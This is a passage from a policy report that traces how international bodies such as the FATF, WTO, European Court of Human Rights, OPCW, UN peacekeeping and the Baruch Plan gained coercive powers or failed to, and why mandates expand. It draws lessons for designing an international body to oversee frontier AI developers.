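Many of the listed governments responded quickly. By February 2001, eight months after the FATF published its first list, seven jurisdictions had passed most or all of the laws they needed (FATF 2001). The FATF examined 47 jurisdictions in 2000 and 2001 and listed 23 of them. Its members imposed countermeasures on only three (Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar), and by October 2006 the list was empty.

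These figures measure changes in law, which a small state can make in months if its banks are at risk. They are weak evidence of how much money criminals laundered. The FATF recognised the problem and also asked for evidence of bank examinations and investigations before it removed a jurisdiction from its list.

The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank objected to the FATF judging countries that had not agreed to a review, and the FATF stopped adding names to its list after 2001. It later resumed listing under a revised procedure that applies to both members and non-members. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote the chapter on institutional design in the Microsoft collection, dates the current "black" and "grey" lists to 2010. She finds that the lists, though officially not coercive, have been extremely effective because banks elsewhere charge clients from listed countries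 more and delay their transactions.

The FATF did all this without inspectors because it could read a country's banking laws. An institution looking for a hidden laboratory or an undisclosed computer program cannot use the same method unless somebody first gives it access.

### Trade: the losing state gives up its veto

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in force from 1948, let a government complain that another had broken the trade rules. A panel of experts heard the case and wrote a report, which became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing state could block it. Many losing states accepted the reports anyway, but in the biggest disputes they often did not. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, blocked two reports that ruled against its restrictions on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994.

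The United States had complained about such vetoes for years. During the 1980s it increasingly used a domestic law, Section 301, to judge foreign trade practices itself and threaten tariffs against countries it found at fault. Other governments strongly disliked this. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, from 1986 to 1994, they accepted a stronger court-like system partly because it would require the United States to bring its complaints there.

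The new treaty created the WTO on 1 January 1995 and reversed the consensus rule. Members now adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Either side can first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. If the loser does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, and the loser cannot block this.

Governments had to accept the whole WTO package, so a state that wanted its guarantees of access to other markets had to accept its rulings too. The United States and the European Community also announced that they would leave the old GATT, so a country that stayed in it would have lost its treaty rights in the two largest markets.

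The banana dispute shows how much the change mattered. The United States and four Latin American countries brought the case again under the new rules and won in 1997, and the EU could no longer block the ruling. The WTO also ruled against the EU's revised import rules, and in 1999 it allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $191.4 million of European trade a year. In April 2001 the EU and the United States agreed on changes to the import rules, and the United States suspended the tariffs that summer. The dispute was not finally settled until 2009.

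The drafters kept the old consensus rule only for appointing Appellate Body judges. The United States came to believe that the judges were imposing obligations that members had never accepted, especially in cases about duties on unfairly cheap imports. It blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, under President Obama, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. An appeal needs three judges, but on 11 December 2019 only one remained, and that judge's term ended a year later.

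Panels still hear cases, but a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and nobody is there to hear the appeal. A losing state can block a ruling by appealing "into the void", as trade lawyers put it. The United States did so in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. More than 50 WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. WTO rulings still bind these members in disputes with each other, but only because they consented a second time.

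### Human rights: optional clauses become compulsory

Governments that ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, accepted its list of rights and allowed other governments to complain about breaches. They could decide separately whether to let individuals complain to the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened cases, and whether to accept the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. Many governments that accepted either option did so for a few years at a time and could then let the commitment lapse.

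Several large states were slow to accept the two clauses. Britain, which feared complaints from its colonies, waited until 1966. France ratified the Convention only in 1974 and allowed individual complaints in 1981. Turkey allowed them in 1987 and accepted the Court in 1990. By then every party to the Convention had accepted both clauses, and a government that refused to renew would have been the only one not bound by them.

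The system's success created pressure for reform. The Commission registered 404 complaints in 1981 and 4,750 in 1997, and many took five years or more to resolve. After 1989 the former communist states of central and eastern Europe began to join, which was likely to bring many more complaints. Governments wanted a simpler procedure, and they did not want new members to gain the prestige of joining while denying their citizens access to the Court.

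Protocol 11, an amendment that governments signed in 1994, abolished the Commission and created a single full-time court. It also removed both optional clauses, so that anyone in a member state could take the government to court without its permission. A government could no longer stop accepting complaints unless it left the Convention. The Protocol could take effect only after every party had ratified it. All of them had done so by October 1997, and it came into force on 1 November 1998. Unanimity was easier to get because each government had already been subject to the obligation.

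The Court delivered fewer than 1,000 judgments in its first 39 years, then delivered its 10,000th in 2008. Its judgments bind the state concerned and often order it to pay compensation, but the Court cannot enforce them itself. A committee of member governments supervises compliance. It can press a state to comply, send the case back to the Court or, as a last resort, expel the state.

Osman Kavala's case shows the limits of that supervision. In December 2019 the Court found that Turkey had jailed Kavala, a businessman and philanthropist, for political reasons, and told Turkey to release him. Turkey kept him in prison, and in April 2022 a Turkish court sentenced him to life. That July the Court ruled that Turkey had broken its duty to obey the first judgment, but Turkey still did not release him. Expelling Turkey would have punished its government, but everyone else in the country would also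 have lost the Court's protection. Russians lost that protection in September 2022, six months after the other governments expelled Russia for invading Ukraine.

### Chemical weapons: a vote to name the attacker

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has checked since 1997 that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. It began with strong powers on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, and inspectors can start one at 12 hours' notice, according to *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024). But no member has ever demanded one, and the OPCW lacked standing authority to say who had carried out a chemical attack.

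That gap became important in Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. After reports of further attacks, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW team that could name those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin that killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed at the end of that year.

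Britain led the effort to replace it. In March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. Britain and ten other states called a special session of the OPCW's members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June the members voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. They also allowed it to help with such an investigation in any other member state that requested one.

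The choice of procedure decided the result. The proposal easily passed as an ordinary decision, which needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Russia argued that the new task went beyond the treaty and needed an amendment, which Russia could have blocked alone because an amendment fails if any member votes against it. Supporters replied that the treaty already required the OPCW to ensure that members carried out its provisions, and that this included naming an attacker. No court ruled on the disagreement. That November, Russia and its allies tried again to stop the work by opposing the budget that paid for it, and lost by 99 votes to 27.

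In their first report, issued in April 2020, the new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria refused to recognise the team or let it into the country, so the investigators worked from interviews, samples and images gathered elsewhere. In April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any state.

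The suspension used a power that had been in the treaty from the beginning. The 2018 vote led to the finding of responsibility that persuaded enough members to use it. The Security Council still controlled heavier penalties, and Wasil describes how stricter measures failed there because Russia supported Syria. The suspension did not change the Syrian government's behaviour. Inspectors gained broad cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in.

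The new power also did little about Russia's own conduct. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not then officially investigate the alleged violations.

### Peacekeeping: from Suez to eastern Congo

The UN's first armed peacekeeping force went to Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France had attacked it in a dispute over the Suez Canal. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly created the force. Because the Assembly can recommend military measures but cannot impose them on a state, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had to obtain Egypt's consent before the troops could enter. Israel refused to have them on its side of the armistice line. The soldiers could fire only in self-defence.

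The force kept the border fairly quiet for ten years. In May 1967, as tension with Israel rose, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told it to leave. Secretary-General U Thant agreed within two days. He had no legal basis for keeping troops in Egypt against its will, and India and Yugoslavia, which had supplied many of the soldiers, were ready to withdraw them. Critics nevertheless accused him of giving way too quickly. War broke out on 5 June, before all the peacekeepers had left.

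The Security Council has stronger authority, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it take military action without the consent of the state concerned. It used force through peacekeepers in Congo in the early 1960s and in Somalia in 1993, and both missions made governments reluctant to try again. The UN's use of force therefore grew unevenly, and more because of particular crises than because of any change in the Charter.

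One such crisis came in November 2012, when M23, a rebel group with Rwandan support, captured the city of Goma in eastern Congo. The UN had about 17,000 peacekeepers in the country and authority to protect civilians by force, yet the troops in Goma did not stop the rebels. On 28 March 2013 the Council unanimously passed Resolution 2098, which added an "intervention brigade" of about 3,000 soldiers from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, with orders to "neutralize" armed groups, alone if necessary. Several governments worried that this would damage the UN's reputation for impartiality, and the resolution established the brigade as an exception, "without creating a precedent".

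By November 2013 the Congolese army and the brigade had defeated M23. Foreign donors had also cut aid to Rwanda over its support for the rebels, so the defeat was not due to military force alone. The brigade achieved less against other armed groups, which hid among civilians. M23 resumed its campaign in late 2021 and captured Goma again in January 2025.

Even with a brigade authorized to attack rebels, the UN depended on the government's consent to stay in Congo almost as much as it had in Egypt. In 2023, after violent protests against the mission, Congo asked it to leave, and by June 2024 the peacekeepers had left the province of South Kivu. The Security Council could legally have kept them there under Chapter VII, but peacekeepers need the host's roads, airports and visas, and few countries would send soldiers to fight both the rebels and the government.

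### What the legal routes have in common

The route an institution took determined who could block the change. Protocol 11 needed every government's agreement, and got it because all of them had already accepted its main obligations. The WTO's founders could instead withhold the new trade benefits from states that didn't accept the new rulings. An AI body could use either method only if it offered something states wanted or had first built a record that made them comfortable with the obligation.

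A vote is faster and can defeat a determined minority, as it did in the OPCW, but it cannot make that minority cooperate afterwards. Syria still kept the investigators out. The new power was worth having anyway because they could gather much of their evidence outside the country.

Penalties imposed by individual members need the fewest signatures and can reach states that never joined, but they let whoever controls the market decide when to enforce the rules. The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities on its own, led the G7's financial advisories in 2000 and pushed for binding trade rulings. It later disabled the WTO's Appellate Body when it disliked the results. Morse considers American support a direct cause of the policy success of ICAO, the FATF and the IAEA. If founders expect some states to ignore the rules on AI, she suggests a similar arrangement in which an international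 body sets standards and outsiders enforce them. She warns that this works only if the outsiders have clear reasons to punish. A government with leading AI developers in its own country may have less reason to penalise them than the FAA had to restrict foreign airlines.

Formal penalties often existed long before anyone used them. The OPCW could already suspend a member's rights, and the Security Council could already order the use of force, but neither used its power until there was a crisis and a sufficient majority. The trade and human rights reforms went further because they took away a state's ability to block a case against itself. Only those two reforms required a new treaty text.

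| Route | Case | Who had to agree | What changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Trade, 1995 | Each state that wanted to join the WTO | The loser could no longer block a ruling | One member can block the appointment of appeal judges |
| Opt-in made compulsory by amendment | Human rights, 1998 | Every party to the Convention | Individuals could sue any member state | A government can defy the Court and remain a member |
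| Majority vote under an existing treaty | Chemical weapons, 2018 | Two-thirds of the members voting | The OPCW could name attackers in Syria | The accused state can keep investigators out |
| Security Council vote under existing powers | Peacekeeping in Congo, 2013 | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | UN troops could attack armed groups | The mission still needs the host's cooperation |
| Assembly resolution, with penalties applied by members | Air safety, 1999 | All ICAO members for the audits; the US and EU alone for their bans | Audits became compulsory for all members | The penalty matters only to states that want access to those markets |
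| Joint listing, with penalties applied by members and banks | Money laundering, 2000 | FATF members, but not the listed states | The FATF could blacklist non-members | A state can pass laws without applying them |

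## What happened to bodies that began with coercive powers?

The six institutions in the last section relied on consent at first and gained stronger enforcement later. Governments have also tried to create bodies that could compel or punish from the start. Four such attempts were the UN Security Council, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the European Coal and Steel Community and the UN inspectorate in Iraq. They differed in whom they were meant to coerce and in why those states or firms accepted it.

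### The Security Council exempts its strongest members

The UN Charter of 1945 gave the Security Council more formal power over states than any earlier international body had held. Its powers under Chapter VII bind every member and range from trade embargoes to armed force. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could only recommend military action.

The UN Security Council could act against any state except its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), because each could veto a measure against itself. Both the Soviet Union and the United States insisted on this. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how American officials looked for a formula that would let the Council override a single permanent member's veto. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone send US forces into a future war without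 its consent, and Congress would not have agreed either.

Smaller states disliked the veto. At the UN's founding conference in San Francisco, Australia proposed keeping it for enforcement but removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes. US Senator Tom Connally told the delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and he tore up a copy as he spoke. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The smaller states accepted the Charter because a UN without the great powers could have done little to protect them.

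The Council was supposed to have military forces it could call on. Under Article 43, members would sign agreements promising troops, bases and other help, and a committee of the five powers' military chiefs would plan their use. The chiefs could not agree on the terms. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to supply forces of the same size and type, while the others wanted to contribute according to their different strengths. The five also disagreed about where to base the troops and how soon to withdraw them after an operation. In August 1948 the committee told the Council that it could make no more progress, and no state has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

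The Council therefore relies on member states to volunteer. In June 1950 it called on members to help South Korea against an invasion from the North, and an American-led force did so. The Council could act only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings in a dispute over China's seat, and he returned in August. From then until Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed compulsory sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia and South Africa. It ordered a trade embargo on Iraq within four days of the invasion and later authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

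The Security Council has used sanctions often since then, but never against a permanent member. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution demanding that it withdraw, and Russia vetoed it. The other members cannot remove the veto power on their own, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

### The Baruch Plan: punishment without a veto

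A year after the San Francisco conference, the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed removing the Security Council veto on that subject alone.

The proposal grew out of a report that Secretary of State James Byrnes commissioned in January 1946 from a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Five consultants did most of the work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity agency, and another member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan they agreed on after seven weeks.

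*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called inspection unworkable as the only means of holding nations to a promise not to build bombs. Most of the steps in producing nuclear fuel for peaceful use are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions behind lawful work in rival countries. The report proposed that nations give up the legal right to do anything "intrinsically dangerous" with atomic energy.

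An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the plants that made material for bombs. Nations could still operate research and power reactors under licence, using fuel the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing is not technically possible, though the consultants believed it was. The scheme would have made cheating easier to spot, because anyone other than the Authority who mined uranium for any purpose would be breaking the rules.

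A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no state gained too much if the system collapsed. The consultants estimated that after seizing a plant, a state would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to respond.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not specify how to respond to a violation. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department's information office, explains that enforcement was left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu instead attributes the omission to the view that punishment was a political matter for the Security Council and the expectation that a serious violation would lead to war.

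President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch thought a year's warning was of little use unless punishment was certain to follow. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they thought unworkable, but Truman sided with Baruch.

In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. Under his plan, no state could use a veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the control system was working, and Baruch gave no date for that.

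The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of an agreement, and then set up a system of control. He rejected any change to the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. However, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators. The veto would have allowed the Soviet Union to block any sanctions against itself.

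Soviet officials also objected to the order of the stages. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority would survey the world's uranium early on, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its deposits while the United States still had its bombs. US Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made the same criticism, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Foreign inspectors might also have revealed bombing targets to an enemy.

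On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in March 1947 the Council sent the subject back for more study. In May 1948 the Commission reported a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

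Historians disagree about whether a better plan could have succeeded. Wu puts much of the blame on American policy, because officials concentrated on a technically sound system and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union might accept. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but the Americans did not explore which cases it meant. Baruch's critics at the time, including Acheson, argued that the quarrel over the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in New York would make little difference.

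Other historians doubt Joseph Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, notes that he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. This may have been only a tactic, because his delegation had been losing the argument by appearing to oppose all inspection. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

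Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes was enough to produce it. By mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope in the talks and was continuing them for propaganda. It had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on western Europe. The Soviet government would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal danger.

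The archival evidence makes Wu's account less persuasive than it was in 1972, when she acknowledged that nobody outside Moscow knew the Soviet reasoning for certain. Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the bomb programme Stalin had already ordered. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb, the plan would have failed even without Baruch's penalties. Its failure therefore does not show that coercive powers alone doom an agreement.

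*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and finds that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One of those works, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That lesson holds whichever explanation of the Baruch Plan's failure is right, and it would also apply to a monitoring body if the lagging country had to reveal its secrets first.

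### Coal and steel: companies accept a higher authority

In May 1950 French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and the six countries signed the Treaty of Paris in April 1951. The High Authority began work in August 1952 under Jean Monnet, the French planner who had devised the scheme.

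The High Authority mainly coerced companies. It could issue binding decisions to them without asking their governments, and it financed itself with a levy on their production. It could fine a firm up to 1% of its annual turnover for withholding information, and up to twice the value of the sales involved for breaking the pricing rules. National authorities had to collect these fines as if their own courts had ordered them. Firms could appeal to a new Court of Justice, and some won. In 1958 the Court cancelled a charge on Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, because the High Authority had left too much discretion to the private bodies that calculated it.

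The High Authority had much less power over governments. If a government persistently broke the treaty, the High Authority could withhold money due to that government or allow the other members to retaliate, but only with the approval of two-thirds of the Council of Ministers, which represented the six governments.

Each government gained something it could not easily have obtained alone. West Germany, which the Allies still partly controlled after Germany's defeat in 1945, escaped their limits on its steel industry and joined as an equal. France secured access to German coal and a say over the industries that had armed Germany in two world wars. Belgium received subsidies, paid for largely by German producers, for its expensive mines. Italy kept tariffs on steel for five years while its mills modernised. The Netherlands and Luxembourg gained secure access to their neighbours' markets.

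Britain, then Europe's largest coal producer, refused to join the European Coal and Steel Community. France required participants to accept the principle of a higher authority before negotiations began, and Britain's Labour government had only recently nationalized the mines. Six other countries went ahead because they could get most of the benefits without Britain.

The High Authority's limits became clear when demand for coal fell in 1958. Cheap oil and American coal were replacing European coal, and more than 20 million tonnes lay unsold at the mines. In early 1959 the High Authority proposed to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas for every mine and fine those that exceeded them. The treaty allowed this only if the Council of Ministers agreed.

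In May the ministers refused. France's new president, Charles de Gaulle, did not want a supranational body to gain more control over French industry. West Germany had already put its own tariff on imported coal and opposed central planning of production. The High Authority settled for smaller measures, such as restricting trade in Belgian coal and helping to pay for the closure of mines. It formally had a strong power but could not use it when the largest members preferred national solutions.

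The European Commission, which took over the High Authority's work in 1967, declared a manifest crisis in steel in October 1980 with the agreement of member governments in the Council. It then imposed production quotas and fined companies that exceeded them. By that time steelmakers in several countries were losing money and their governments were paying heavily to keep them open, so those governments had more reason to accept common limits.

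### UNSCOM: inspection of a defeated country

Iraq had little choice but to accept the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which worked there alongside the IAEA after the Gulf War. Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the ceasefire terms, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, under UNSCOM's supervision. The embargo imposed in 1990 would continue until Iraq complied. Iraq accepted the terms three days later but called them unjust.

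UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without delay, take documents, question staff, fly over the country and destroy the banned weapons it found. It used an American U-2 spy plane and its own helicopters. Iraq resisted from the start. In September 1991 Iraqi troops surrounded inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors kept the documents after the Security Council intervened.

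UNSCOM destroyed, or watched Iraq destroy, 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 3,000 tonnes of their ingredients. Its inspectors also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. They traced imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, which was far more than Iraq's hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. In 1996 UNSCOM had Iraq demolish Al Hakam, its main anthrax factory.

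The inspectors had no army, so they depended on the embargo and the threat of American force, both of which lost effect over time. The embargo hurt ordinary Iraqis much more than their rulers, and France, Russia and China wanted to ease it. Iraq also came to doubt that complying would end the embargo. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, and in October 1998 a new US law made it American policy to support Saddam's removal.

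Iraq stopped all cooperation at the end of that month. It backed down in November when American bombers were on their way, but in December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that it was still obstructing inspections. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi leaders, which strengthened Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies. The Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body in December 1999, but Iraq did not admit its inspectors until November 2002, when it faced the threat of invasion.

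UNSCOM had achieved more than most governments realised. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its hidden stocks in 1991 and had not rebuilt them. But Iraq had destroyed many of them in secret and could not prove it. UNSCOM could compel access to find factories and documents, but it could not recover records that no longer existed or establish that nothing remained. The United States and Britain treated those gaps as evidence of hidden weapons.

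### Why some states accepted coercion from the start

The six coal and steel states were few enough to bargain over what each would receive, and the benefits began early. Baruch offered the Soviet Union a share in peaceful atomic energy and an eventual end to the American bomb, but the Soviets would have had to give up their secrets first. The coal and steel scheme could also work without Britain, whereas a plan to control atomic weapons was useless without the Soviet Union. A small group of states could therefore create a coercive AI body for their own developers, but would do little about frontier models built elsewhere.

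Iraq's defeat made its agreement unnecessary, but the coercive powers lasted only while the victors were willing to enforce them together. No government with leading AI developers is in Iraq's position. An AI body is more likely to gain coercive powers by exempting powerful states, which will often support rules that they can stop anyone from applying to them. This would be a bad trade for the body, because the states with the strongest claim to an exemption would be those that host the most capable models.

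The High Authority offers a more useful precedent because it coerced companies. In 1959, governments refused to let it plan their coal industries, but they had let it tax and fine coal companies for years. Most frontier AI developers are also companies, so governments might more readily accept an international body with direct powers over developers than one that could punish states. Governments would still have to decide whether the body could act against a company whose own government wanted to protect it.

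## Why do mandates expand?

The High Authority could fine companies from the start because six governments had written that power into its treaty. A body that began with monitoring would have to gain such a power later, through mandate expansion. Mandate expansion is any growth in an institution's tasks or powers, whether members amend the founding text or officials and governments interpret it more broadly. Scholars have proposed several causes, but most of their evidence is about institutions that took up new subjects, and much less is about institutions that gained coercive powers.

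### Wider scope and stronger powers

In 1970, Philippe Schmitter, a political scientist who studied regional integration, distinguished two ways an organisation can grow. It can take on new subjects without gaining authority, which he called "spill-around", or gain authority over the subjects it already handles, which he called "build-up".

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is an example of spill-around. Its members adopted a declaration on the human genome in 1997, another on bioethics in 2005 and a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, none of which binds states. The 1998 reform of the European Court of Human Rights was closer to build-up. The list of rights stayed the same, but governments could no longer choose whether to face complaints.

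An AI body that began by testing frontier models and later also studied AI's effects on employment would have a wider scope but no more power to make developers admit its staff.

### Crises that expose a gap

A crisis can show many governments at once that their institution could not prevent or even detect a harm. Opponents of reform then find the old rules harder to defend. The discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme weakened the case for the old nuclear inspection rules after 1991. Slower changes can also expand mandates. Decolonisation almost doubled the UN's membership between 1945 and 1960, and the new members pressed it to do more about economic development.

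Crises are easy to overrate as a cause of mandate expansion, because people remember the ones that led to reform. A severe crisis that brought few new powers would count against the theory, and Covid-19 comes close. The pandemic showed how little the World Health Organization (WHO) could do if a government withheld information. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) recall in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* that President Trump threatened to leave the WHO because, he said, it had failed in its mandate. Members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it expressly denies WHO staff any authority to order national measures such as lockdowns. A crisis may explain why governments reopen a mandate in a particular year, but it does not explain which powers they add.

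### Founding texts that leave room

Founders cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes choose vague words because they cannot agree on exact ones. The people who later apply the text have to decide what it covers. At the end of the San Francisco conference, US President Harry Truman predicted that the UN Charter, like the American constitution, would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". Members have rarely amended the Charter since, mainly to add seats to two UN councils, and most of the organization's growth has come through practice.

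In *To Reform the World* (2017), the legal scholar Guy Fiti Sinclair traces how three international organisations expanded their work without treaty amendments. Governments created the International Labour Organization in 1919 to draft labour standards, but by the 1930s its officials were travelling abroad to advise on social insurance. The UN began to send armed peacekeepers in the 1950s. "There's nothing in the charter about that," Sinclair remarks in Victoria University of Wellington's *Nation building and the making of modern states* (2017). The World Bank's articles require it to consider only economic matters when it lends. In 1990 its chief lawyer, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that it could address a country's governance if this affected the economy, and the Bank later funded reforms of courts and civil services.

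Sinclair argues that officials and governments justified such steps as necessary to build modern states on a broadly Western model. He also accepts, in *State Formation, Liberal Reform, and the Growth of International Organizations* (Sinclair, 2015), that many organisations have not expanded. The three he studies all expanded, so they show that an institution can grow without an amendment, but not that institutions usually do.

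The three organisations also gained very different amounts of coercive power. The labour advisers could not compel anyone. UN troops in Congo used force in the early 1960s. The World Bank could withhold money from a government that rejected its conditions, though that government had asked for the loan.

Vague mandates appear to lead to expansion only alongside other conditions. Heldt and colleagues studied 16 UN institutions to find which combinations of conditions were present when institutions overstepped their mandates. Those with vague mandates overstepped them only where they also had extensive authority and staffing rules that favoured their management. Others overstepped when they had both such staffing rules and wide access to outside groups, whether or not their mandates were vague.

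Heldt and colleagues inferred overstepping from what members did afterwards, such as hiring an evaluator, setting up an oversight committee or cutting the budget or staff. This measure is awkward because, as the study acknowledges, members may cut a budget for many other reasons. Still, the result is a warning that governments hoping to contain an AI body by drafting its mandate precisely may need to give as much attention to who appoints its staff.

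### Implied powers

Lawyers can also infer powers that are not written in a treaty. In September 1948 members of Lehi, a Zionist armed group, murdered the UN's mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for such an injury. The UN Charter did not provide for such claims.

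In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN has, by "necessary implication", the powers essential to its duties. The judges reasoned that the UN had to send people to dangerous places and needed to be able to bring claims for their injuries itself. A victim's own government might be unable or unwilling to claim, and an official who relied on that government for protection would be less independent of it. All 15 judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, and 11 agreed that it could also claim for the victim's.

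Green Hackworth, the American judge, dissented on whether the UN could claim for the victim's losses. He argued that an implied power must help to carry out a power that the Charter expressly grants. The majority instead inferred powers from the UN's general duties, an approach that allows far more of them. If an AI body had a duty to keep frontier AI safe, its lawyers could describe almost any power as essential to that duty.

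The International Court of Justice returned to the subject in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), after the Soviet Union refused to pay for the peacekeeping forces in Egypt and Congo and France refused to pay for the one in Congo. The judges found, by nine votes to five, that the costs of both forces were legitimate UN expenses. They presumed that an action was within the UN's powers if it was appropriate for fulfilling one of the UN's stated purposes. A state that objects to a new activity has to overcome that presumption, and the Charter gives no court the authority to annul UN actions.

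The judges were more careful about coercion, reasoning that only the Security Council could order enforcement action against a state. The General Assembly could send troops to Egypt because Egypt had agreed to receive them. The opinion therefore gave the UN more freedom to act with a state's consent, but left enforcement to the Security Council.

The opinion did not produce the money either. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* points out that the Court had not ruled on what members had to pay, and France and the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay. Under the Charter, a state two years behind with its payments loses its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly avoided formal votes for most of its 1964–65 session so that it would not have to apply the rule. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting that the rule be applied.

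The Court has also limited implied powers. In 1996 it declined to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was legal. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the weapons' health effects, but held that the legality of their use was outside the WHO's mandate.

Some institutions grow just as readily without a court's approval, which weakens the case that implied powers cause mandates to expand. The UN sent troops to Egypt six years before the International Court of Justice endorsed the practice, and the FATF expanded without a founding treaty to interpret. Legal doctrine probably matters more when members later dispute a change than when officials first make it.

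### Staff who enlarge their own task

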